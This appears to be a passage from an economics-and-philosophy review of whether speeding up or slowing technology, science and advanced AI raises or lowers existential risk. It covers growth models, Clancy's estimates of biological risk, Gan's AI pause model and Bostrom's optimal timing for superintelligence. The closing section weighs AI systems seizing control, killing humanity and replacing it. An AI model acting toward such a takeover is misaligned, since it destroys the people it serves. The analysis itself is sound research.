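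How much consumption society gives up to reduce risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, if people become four times as rich, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to them as before, and an extra 1 per cent of their income is worth half as much. But their lives are worth at least as much as before, so they will accept a larger percentage cut in consumption for the same reduction in risk. If γ is greater than 1, this effect is strong enough to make X finite. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

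The hazard therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich, a pattern that economists call a *Kuznets curve*. In a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. Leaping ten years ahead today would reduce X by 0.011 and raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The simulated planner discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, so these results do not depend on much concern for distant generations.

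Expected growth also helps. If people think the future will be richer, they have more to lose from a catastrophe and will spend more on safety before the growth arrives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast. In the simulation, society also eventually gives up nearly all of its potential consumption for safety, because in the long run potential consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and actual consumption at only 0.8 per cent. Even then, the hazard falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, and most of the risk comes after the peak.

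The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect any such decline. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's early version made risk depend on consumption, whereas growing technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Cutting consumption might then do little to reduce them.

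Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers Thorstad's doubt, and it partly does, because the hazard now depends directly on technology. But they still assume that people can always make themselves safe enough by consuming less. That is reasonable for a polluting industry or a risky factory process, but less clearly so for a technology that a few people could use to start a pandemic, since the rest of the world could give up a great deal without stopping them. If β is no greater than α, society can't lower the hazard even by putting all its growth into safety, and the pace of growth makes no difference to survival. So the doubt still applies to the size of β, which nobody has measured.

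### When speed itself is dangerous

Transition risk requires a hazard that depends on how fast technology is moving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where the exponent ζ measures how strongly speed adds to the danger in a given year. With policy held fixed, adding up the risk level by level gives

X = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, speed cancels out of the formula, because going twice as fast doubles the danger in each year and halves the number of years. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology is like another pull of the trigger. The table applies different values of ζ to the stretch of development that carries a 9.5 per cent risk at normal speed.

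| Effect of speed on the yearly hazard | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ζ = 0) | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Weak (ζ = 0.5) | 13.2% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Proportional (ζ = 1) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Strong (ζ = 2) | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

ζ could be greater than 1 if several risky experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, perhaps because researchers have no time to learn from one before starting the next.

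If all the risk comes from new steps, the safest course is to stop for good, because the civilization then never takes the remaining steps, whereas slowing down only postpones them. Someone who accepts Jones's assumption could therefore support a permanent halt and be indifferent to a delay.

A good policy response makes acceleration less dangerous. A sensible planner tightens the rules as development speeds up, and some precautions, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, cost no more for ten experiments than for one. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values in the simulation, the policy response raises the threshold from 1 to 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because other precautions, such as protective equipment, must be bought for each laboratory.

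Reality probably contains both kinds of risk, and then there may be a best speed. Suppose civilization moves through the hundred-year stretch at m times its normal speed. State risk is s a year, and it lasts for 100/m years. Transition risk is c a year at normal speed and grows with the square of the speed, so over the whole stretch it comes to 100cm. Together,

X = 100(s/m + cm)

which is smallest when m = √(s/c). If s is 0.08 per cent and c is 0.02 per cent, the best speed is twice the normal one, and the risk falls from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent. At four times normal speed it is back at 9.5 per cent.

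The later versions of the paper focus on this best speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate of technology is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, society faces no trade-off, because faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, the best rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The 2026 version keeps the same two components of risk, which Gan describes as one that accrues with time and one that accrues with progress.

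2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely does not follow from its theorem. If we swap the two hazards in the example, so that s is 0.02 per cent and c is 0.08 per cent, the safest speed is half the normal one. That speed is still positive, as the theorem requires, but the world would be safer if it slowed down. The theorem rules out a permanent halt as the safest policy wherever state risk exists. To know whether the present pace is too fast or too slow, we would need to know the size of both risks and how transition risk responds to speed.

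Ord mentions a similar argument. Some people think the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5 per cent a year. If they are right, speeding up growth would be good when the rate is 2 per cent and might be bad when it is 5.

### Technology against the calendar

All these results treat the world's defences either as part of technology or as a response to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show what can happen otherwise. Suppose that laws, institutions and other safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. The hazard rate is then

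δ = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^−2

The danger grows with technology and shrinks as safeguards improve. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). The total hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Accelerating technology from a k below 1 to a k above 1 therefore reduces the chance of survival to zero.

If we multiply the hazard by 0.05, so that it starts at 5 per cent a year, we can compare k = 0.5 with k = 1.5 in years.

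| Time from now | Chance of surviving until then, k = 0.5 | Chance of surviving until then, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 91% | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 91% | 0.005% |
| For ever | 90.5% | 0 |

The hazard falls every year in both histories. After a century it is about 0.005 per cent with slow technology and 0.5 per cent with fast technology. Life in the faster world keeps getting safer, but catastrophe is still certain eventually because the hazard falls too slowly. A milder acceleration, raising k from 0.5 to 0.8, still lowers the chance of surviving for ever from 90.5 to 78 per cent.

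In this example, inventions arrive in the same order at every speed, but the rest of society is in a different state when each one arrives. A technology might arrive after only a few decades of institutional learning instead of a century. So even a uniform speed-up of technology changes the order of technological developments relative to other changes in society. Ord's uniform shift avoids this by definition because it moves laws and moral norms forward too. No increase in research funding could do that, since treaties would still take years to negotiate and officials would still need time to learn from their mistakes.

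How bad this is depends on how strongly safeguards respond to technology. Suppose x is A^(−a) × (1 + t)^(−2), where a measures the strength of that response. If a is 0, as in the example above, survival is possible only if k is below 1. If a is 0.5, the limit on k rises to 2. If a is 1, improvements in safety cancel the added danger, and speed makes no difference. If a is above 1, k has no upper limit, and faster technology makes survival more likely.

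Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimal planner responds to danger strongly enough to make speeding up safe, while in their counterexample there is no response at all. Real societies are surely somewhere in between, since they tighten rules when a danger becomes obvious, but often late.

AI research may have a similar problem. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than making AI safe. If so, extra money and computing power would bring the danger forward by more than the protection, even if both fields grew at the same rate.

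### Rivalry between states

The researcher Carl Shulman made the more basic objection that Aschenbrenner's draft assumed away most of the problem. In the draft's model, one planner chooses between consumption and safety for the whole world. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, which countries built because they feared one another. A country that fears conquest may accept a risk of global catastrophe however rich it is.

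Rivalry could affect the model in two ways, with different consequences for a speed-up. The milder one is that countries neglect safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten equal countries each bear the full cost of their own restraint but count only their own tenth of the benefit. By a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, the hazard then peaks about eighty years later, at nearly 1 per cent a year, and the chance of survival falls from 65 per cent to about 10. This doesn't reverse the conclusion about speed, because each country still spends more on safety as it gets richer. The hazard therefore falls in the end, and faster growth makes that happen sooner.

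The conclusion can reverse if wealth also funds the danger. When two rivals both get richer, each can afford more weapons and a larger research programme to keep up with the other. A treaty might remove the problem, but treaties depend on diplomacy and trust, which may not improve faster just because the economy grows faster. The hazard then resembles the calendar example more than the Kuznets curve.

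One reply to Shulman was that governments neglect future generations even more than they neglect other countries, so taking a longer view would improve safety most. Shulman answered that a longer view can make conflict worse, because governments that care more about the future have more reason to fight for control of it. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war, partly because they feared lasting totalitarian rule.

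Wealth might still lead some competitors to stop racing. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) finds that if racing makes competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, though they often take more risk along the way than would be best for everyone.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their stronger results depend on good policy. They write that, except for risks that come from development itself, slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even a planner with an ordinary discount rate would. This shows policy is failing now. Whether faster growth would help depends on whether governments would correct the failure as they became richer, and the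 model assumes they would.

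## Does a general boost to science move all technologies forward equally?

Governments and charities can speed up science by paying for research, training scientists or building better instruments, and each of these helps some fields more than others. A boost to science therefore brings many technologies forward and also changes the length of time between some of them. The models of faster growth leave out this second effect because they treat technology as a single quantity that rises at one speed.

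### Why fields respond by different amounts

Extra money helps most in fields held back by a shortage of money. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, doubling the laboratory's budget will not produce the results much sooner. Another treatment may already work but lack a regulator's approval. Even an invention on the market can take decades to reach most people. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites an estimate that countries adopt new technologies after an average lag of 44 years.

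A general boost to science would also advance some weapons more than others. Clancy draws on a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, whereas would-be nuclear terrorists have lacked materials. Advances in biology would therefore bring engineered viruses closer, but advances in physics would do little to help someone who can't get uranium.

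Clancy's estimates imply a very uneven response. He attributes about 30 per cent of the value of technological progress to inventions that draw directly on science, 50 per cent to those that draw on it indirectly, and 20 per cent to those that do not need it. He assumes that if all scientific research stopped for a year, progress would fall by half in the first group, by a fifth in the second and not at all in the third. Overall, progress would fall by a quarter (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Clancy admits that some of these figures are rather arbitrary.

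The Industrial Revolution followed a similar pattern. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) analyses patent records and finds that closeness to scientific writing was associated with more innovative patents only from about 1760. The link was strongest in a few industries, including engines, glass, metallurgy and mining.

General-purpose tools can be just as selective. FQxI's article *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans and colleagues published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, but the tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas.

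### Spillovers and bottlenecks

Work on one technology often speeds up another, an effect economists call a *spillover*. An experiment on how a virus evades the immune system might help both vaccine designers and people who want a deadlier virus. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long. He thought attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

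A *bottleneck* is a lagging field that delays the others. For example, if scientists design a vaccine five years early, it protects nobody until factories can make it.

Both effects eat into a lead. Take the two-technology model again, with a danger D, a protection P and a hazard of 1 per cent a year in between. Suppose a research programme could bring P forward by L years, but P loses a share w of that lead while it waits for other fields, and a share s spills over to D. The gap then narrows by

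L(1 − w − s)

If half of a five-year lead is lost to spillovers, D arrives two and a half years sooner, and the gap narrows by that much instead of by five years.

| Programme | D arrives | P arrives | Gap | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 20 | year 30 | 10 years | 90.5% |
| Five-year lead, nothing lost | year 20 | year 25 | 5 years | 95.1% |
| Half the lead spills over | year 17.5 | year 25 | 7.5 years | 92.8% |
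| The same, and P waits one year | year 17.5 | year 26 | 8.5 years | 91.9% |
| The same, and P waits three years | year 17.5 | year 28 | 10.5 years | 90.0% |

In the last row, the programme does harm even though it brings the protection forward as intended. This can happen because the research spills over as soon as scientists publish it, even if no one can use the protection yet.

Modellers often have to assume a value for s. In some scenarios in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a unit of computing power spent on AI safety speeds up AI capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capabilities directly. If a developer spends 90 units on capabilities and 10 on safety, the total is 92 effective units of capability research. Moving another 10 units from capabilities to safety lowers this to 84, a drop of 8 instead of 10, so the spillover cancels a fifth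 of the intended slowdown.

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) give the example of car makers, who could not mass-produce fully electric cars with better software and sensors alone. They also needed a better battery, which eventually came in the form of the lithium-ion battery. The economists also compared 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. Where productivity growth among an industry's suppliers was twice as uneven, measured by its variance, the industry's own productivity grew about 0.9 percentage points more slowly. They found a similar pattern in patents. They calculate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if this unevenness had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level.

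The 0.9-point estimate deserves caution. A published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that the theory doesn't explain the main turning points in American productivity since the Second World War, and criticizes the dataset behind it. The estimate is also a correlation, although Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results when they used technological trends outside the United States to isolate the effect.

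In the simulations in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), raising the growth rate of one technology in a linked network lowered the level that the whole network reached. The technologies stagnated sooner when growth outran the spread of knowledge between them. Because the network is stylized, the result shows only that such an outcome is possible.

Ord expects a milder effect, in which fields that have not advanced hold back those that have. Bottlenecks and spillovers both narrow the gaps between fields, so an uneven boost should gradually come to resemble a uniform shift. These effects can't be very strong, however, since Acemoglu and colleagues find that productivity growth became more uneven over the decades they studied.

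### Clancy's year without science

Clancy, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether making science more effective would do more good than harm. He estimates the value of an extra year of science by comparing the world as it is with one in which all scientific research stops for a year and then resumes. A reform could gain that year gradually. In an extract on Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours Podcast* page, he imagines a better way of choosing peer reviewers that makes science 10 per cent faster, which would put it about a year ahead after ten years.

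The pause would leave people 0.25 per cent poorer at every later date. It would also make them less healthy. Global life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that, or roughly ten weeks. He assumes these gains arrive slowly, with a discovery taking 20 years to become a technology in the leading countries and the technology taking another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

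Research could do harm sooner than it does good. Clancy supposes that around 2038 biology will cross a threshold beyond which small groups can engineer deadly viruses, and he calls the period after it the *time of perils*. Because a new virus can cross the world in weeks, the same year of research might do harm within 15 years but good only after 74. In the model, a one-year pause in research delays the threshold by one year.

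Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a child born just as the danger begins. An extra year of science adds a year of danger, in which the child has a chance d of dying. If the child dies, there will be no grandchild either, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits come too late for the child, but they make the grandchild's life better by 0.125 per cent through income and 0.261 per cent through health. The two sides balance when

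2d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which gives a d of about 0.19 per cent a year. If the danger is greater than that, the family is better off with the pause.

Clancy's preferred model covers every generation and allows for medical progress slowing as it gets harder, which gives a break-even point of 0.13 per cent a year. The model also discounts later benefits, because Clancy puts a 2 per cent chance each year on an upheaval, such as transformative AI, after which past trends would no longer be a guide. A benefit 74 years away counts for about 22 per cent of its value.

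The risk estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 170 people in 2022. About half were *superforecasters*, who had good records on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists. They debated one another and then revised their forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median biosecurity expert gave about 10 per cent, but only 14 such experts took part. Clancy needed many further assumptions to turn answers like these into yearly risks.

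| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of a dollar spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Extra chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which the pause is better | about 19,000 years | about 95 years |

The second row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no new danger, the figure would be 69. Science is therefore the much better use of the money on either group's forecasts, as long as nobody expects extinction. For the two uses to break even, the danger would have to be about 60 times what the superforecasters expect and over three times what the experts expect.

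### Earlier benefits against a lower chance of survival

Up to this point the comparison is about timing. With the extra year of science, people get richer and healthier sooner and face engineered viruses sooner, and some of them die, but civilization ends up in the same place. Extinction changes where it ends up. Let F be the value of everything that would follow the upheaval, and d_x the yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils. One more year of danger costs approximately

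d_x × F

Clancy measures F in years of the present world, with today's population and quality of life. The last row of the table gives the value of F at which this loss cancels the gain from timing.

We can work backwards from that row to find the timing gain, which is small. On the superforecasters' figures, 19,000 years multiplied by 0.00016 per cent is 0.03 years, so an extra year of science is worth about 11 days of the present world. On the experts' figures, it is worth about 8 days. If the future is worth a million years, one more year of danger reduces that value by 1.6 years on the superforecasters' figures and by more than 200 years on the experts', so the pause is better in both cases.

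So the choice of forecasters changes the answer only for someone who values the future at between about 95 and 19,000 years of the present world. Below that range, the extra year of science is better on both sets of forecasts, and above it the pause is. A future much like the present, with incomes growing by 1 per cent a year, is worth 95 years at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and 19,000 years at a rate of 0.05 per cent. Many economists would find the first rate reasonable. The second is still too high for someone like Ord, who rejects pure time preference and thinks civilization could last for millions of years.

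Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say gave lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests a general pessimism. In an older survey, specialists' central estimates implied nearly three biological attacks by the groups they considered between 2013 and 2022, when there seems to have been one. This is reasonable evidence that the experts' figures are too high, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in 625,000 a year from, say, one in 50,000. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to develop.

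### Does the pause delay only the danger?

In the main model, faster science brings forward the start of the time of perils but not its end. The danger lasts until the upheaval, which has the same 2 per cent chance of coming each year however fast science moves. Clancy's reason is that companies, rather than universities, drive progress in AI. In the two-technology model, an extra year of science moves D but not P. The harm in Clancy's result therefore comes from widening the gap between them, which a uniform shift would not do.

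Clancy considers two ways this could be wrong. One is that scientists may already have made the discoveries attackers need, leaving only further progress in AI before attackers could build a weapon. A pause would then delay the benefits of science without delaying the danger, and extra science would be worth having at any level of risk.

Science might also end the danger it begins. During the Covid-19 pandemic, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about the disease. The experts in the tournament expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall by almost 70 per cent after 2050. Clancy argues that if faster science brings forward both the start and the end of the danger, civilization spends less time in between. This is true of a lasting increase in the pace of science, as in the growth models, but a one-time gain of a year before 2038 would leave the dangerous period as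 long as before.

Better science might also make each dangerous year less deadly. The time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so an extra year raises the total risk by about 2 per cent. To offset this, science would have to cut the yearly risk by the same proportion. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 per cent.

He has another argument for permanently faster science. Governments and large companies can afford new technologies years before small groups can, and most large organizations want to prevent attacks. If the delay is 20 years and the number of capabilities grows by 2 per cent a year, large organizations have 49 per cent more of them than small groups do. At 3 per cent growth, they have 81 per cent more. The advantage shrinks if AI helps small groups catch up faster, and the argument doesn't cover attacks by governments. The calculation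 also gives every capability equal weight, though a single virus might defeat many defences.

Clancy estimates about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He gets this by multiplying a one-in-four chance that the experts are right, an even chance that it is not too late for a delay to help, and an even chance that science cannot speed civilization to safety. He declines to multiply the 6 per cent by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience.

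If faster science has no effect on extinction in the other 94 per cent of cases, the expected loss is, as a rough estimate, 6 per cent of 0.0229 per cent, or about 14 millionths of the future. This equals the timing gain if the future is worth about 2,000 years of the present world. Someone who values the future more than that can therefore agree with all of Clancy's probabilities and still prefer the pause.

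### Broad acceleration or selective support?

Broad acceleration has large ordinary benefits that reach almost everyone. Clancy (2026), in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, imagines that American income per person grows by 2.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent for a single year. The extra $90 a year for each American is worth $765 billion over 25 years, and 1.8 days of additional life are worth $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. This rough calculation includes no cost for new dangers.

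With a broad policy, funders also don't have to predict what each discovery will lead to. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the American military built GPS without foreseeing its use in farming or ride hailing. Supporting one technology can remove a bottleneck for dozens of others, some of them dangerous. Better batteries led to electric cars and to small drones that armies now use as weapons.

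Clancy recommends separate policies for speeding up science and reducing risk. He compares this with cutting taxes to encourage growth while subsidizing renewable energy to limit climate change. Unusually dangerous research, such as experiments that make viruses more transmissible, would be an exception.

Ord argues for supporting progress selectively. If advancing everything together would be harmful, but advancing some parts would still be good, then advancing the rest must be even worse than advancing everything. He suspects that moral and institutional progress are among the good parts, and that this might even be a reason to delay some science and technology.

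Selective support depends on funders being able to steer research, which they can do to some extent. Clancy reports that funding from the US National Institutes of Health across 107 categories of disease roughly follows the number of deaths each causes. The institute responsible for infectious diseases grew much faster than the others after the AIDS epidemic began, and again when the government came to fear bioterrorism. But in these cases funders were responding to dangers that people had already recognized. Steering research away from a danger that nobody has yet seen is harder, and AI tools that draw scientists towards established fields may make it harder still.

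Funders also have to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen thinks this is often clear for existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but much less clear for future ones. He recommends that independent reviewers from varied backgrounds regularly reassess these judgments.

Selective support should work best late in a technology's development. Basic research on viruses has many possible uses, so s is likely to be high. An attacker would learn very little from sewage monitoring, mask stockpiles or vaccine factories, and funding them shortens the delay that would otherwise use up a protection's lead. For anyone who values the future at more than a few thousand years of the present world, these are safer to fund than a general increase in biological research. Clancy's extinction argument gives no similar reason to hold back fields that have little to do with engineered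 viruses.

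## When would delaying advanced AI change more than the date?

Funders who want a protection to arrive before a danger can also try to delay the danger. Many people now propose this for advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They want the option of slowing it to allow more time for security measures and stronger oversight.

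Delaying advanced AI changes the outcome only if something improves in the meantime. If AI companies, safety researchers and diplomats all stopped work for ten years and then resumed, they would face the same machines with the same knowledge, and existing dangers would have had ten more years to do harm. If only AI is delayed, safety research, computer security and laws can keep improving, so that people are better protected when it arrives. But rival companies and chip makers also keep working, and people keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured.

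### A year's pause, with and without safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Capability F rises from 0, an AI that can fully automate software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI is

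λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state risk of running a model with capability F, and the second is the transition risk of moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at its usual rate removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. These figures are judgments, and Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys put the risk at only 5 to 10 per cent. The figures are still useful for comparing ways to use a 12-month pause at the start of the climb. However the pause is used, the company then follows its original path exactly a year late.

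| During the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Safety research stops too | 75.7% |
| All computing power serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research continues at its usual rate | 40% |
| Computing power moves from capability research to safety research | 15% |

Gan reports the last two results, and the second and third follow from the same formula. Each of the four pauses delays AI by a year. A complete freeze makes things slightly worse, because the existing model stays in use for longer and nobody learns anything. When all computing power serves customers, the company still learns something from watching its models at work.

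An extra month of pause is worthwhile if m × A is greater than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of staying at the current level of AI for the month. At the start, m × A is about 0.119 and w is 0.002. Near the end, the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains, so a pause with the usual safety research does more harm than good after month 15.9. Starting later can still be better than starting immediately if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive between the weakest model and the strongest, and knowledge loses half its value, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.

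The company also has to restrain itself after the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company can repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could put the rest into safety, but it could also put half into capability research again and advance faster than it would have without the pause. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause during which hardware and algorithms keep improving could end in a more explosive and riskier advance.

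### Bostrom's optimal delay for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks how long people should wait if only the interests of those now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die during a delay permanently miss out on any cure for ageing that superintelligence makes possible. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

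He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

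People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p_0 be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which it falls, so that the risk after t years is p_0·exp(−rt). Let m_0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m_1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that maximizes expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p_0(m_0 + r)/(m_0 − m_1)]

or zero if this is negative. It is worth waiting another year as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths of people whom a successful launch would have saved.

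| Risk today | Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2% | none | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the initial risk. If safety work reduces the risk by only 2 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that people do better to accept a 50 per cent risk immediately. A short delay is enough if the risk falls by 90 per cent a year. Long delays make sense only between these rates, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

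But safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Researchers can study only weaker systems until the decisive one exists, and then they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should base the launch date on the results, launching early if the system passes and continuing to work on safety if it fails.

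Bostrom does not recommend a policy on this basis, because a real pause could backfire. It might push research into secret military projects or less careful countries, or require enforcement that becomes oppressive. He worries less about the leading company using its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

The assumed death rate strongly affects the simplest version of the model. Bostrom assumes 40 years of remaining life with an even risk of death, which implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of eight billion people a year, because most people now alive will die later. Using 0.8 per cent raises the best delay in the first row of the table from 8 months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. An immediate launch would again be best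 with a discount rate of 3 per cent and a much better quality of life after superintelligence, but the number of people now dying does not by itself justify such a short delay.

### Future generations and consent

The paper leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work. On that view, the main downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilization first.

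Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The chance of survival is highest if people wait about 29 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9 per cent. Civilization then has a 96 per cent chance of surviving both dangers, compared with 80 per cent if it launches AI at once. But at Bostrom's assumed death rate, about half the people now alive would die during the wait. On the other view, the same rate of safety progress justifies a wait of only 8 months.

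The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for publishing the first calculation without the second. Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström fears policymakers will treat the result as advice. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their deaths, and Häggström himself cares about future generations. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

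That last claim is a guess about public opinion, but the objection does not depend on it. If people now alive care about what happens after them, a model that counts only their years of life leaves out part of what they would lose. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their grandchildren and their concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out, but this argument does not cover people who have not yet been born.

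Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A patient may choose risky surgery, but a few companies building superintelligence would be choosing the risk for everyone. This objection is harder to ignore because Bostrom himself finds that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

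### Would replacement by AI be a different destination?

A 29-year delay makes sense only if an AI catastrophe would destroy civilization's whole future. Some supporters of faster AI deny that it would. They accept Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste for an asteroid that leaves the Earth lifeless, but argue that AI systems that destroyed humanity would survive and could build a civilization and settle the stars. The loss would then be the eight billion people alive at the time, an immense disaster but one that we could weigh directly against the lives AI might save. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay is not if it cuts the risk by only one.

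Both judgments are right if all that matters is how many people now alive would die. At today's rate, about 62 million people die in a year, while ten percentage points of risk amount to 800 million expected deaths. Over a decade, about 620 million people would die, while one percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

The argument also affects which outcomes count as different. If all that matters is whether intelligent life from Earth spreads through space, human survival and replacement by AI have much the same outcome. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe allows this view, since his "humanity" need not be biologically human. Under that definition, replacement is an existential catastrophe only if the AI civilization would achieve just a small part of what was possible.

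One reply is that a machine civilization might achieve nothing of value, because the machines might not be conscious. Bostrom has called such a future a Disneyland without children. Defenders of the argument answer that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can have experiences. That shows at most that the machines could be conscious. Even if they were, they might use the galaxy for something almost worthless. And if they had gained control by killing everyone, that would be a bad sign about their values.

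Let ρ be the expected value of an AI civilization's future as a fraction of the value of humanity's. Lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point then adds 1 per cent of (1 − ρ) times the value of humanity's future. If ρ is 0.9, this is worth 10,000 units in the million-year example, compared with at most 9 for moving all progress by a year. The long-term stakes would disappear only if ρ were almost exactly 1. If ρ were greater than 1, replacement would be an improvement in the long run, which is not what the argument was meant to show. So the long-term effects still dominate, but their size and direction depend on what the AI systems would be like.

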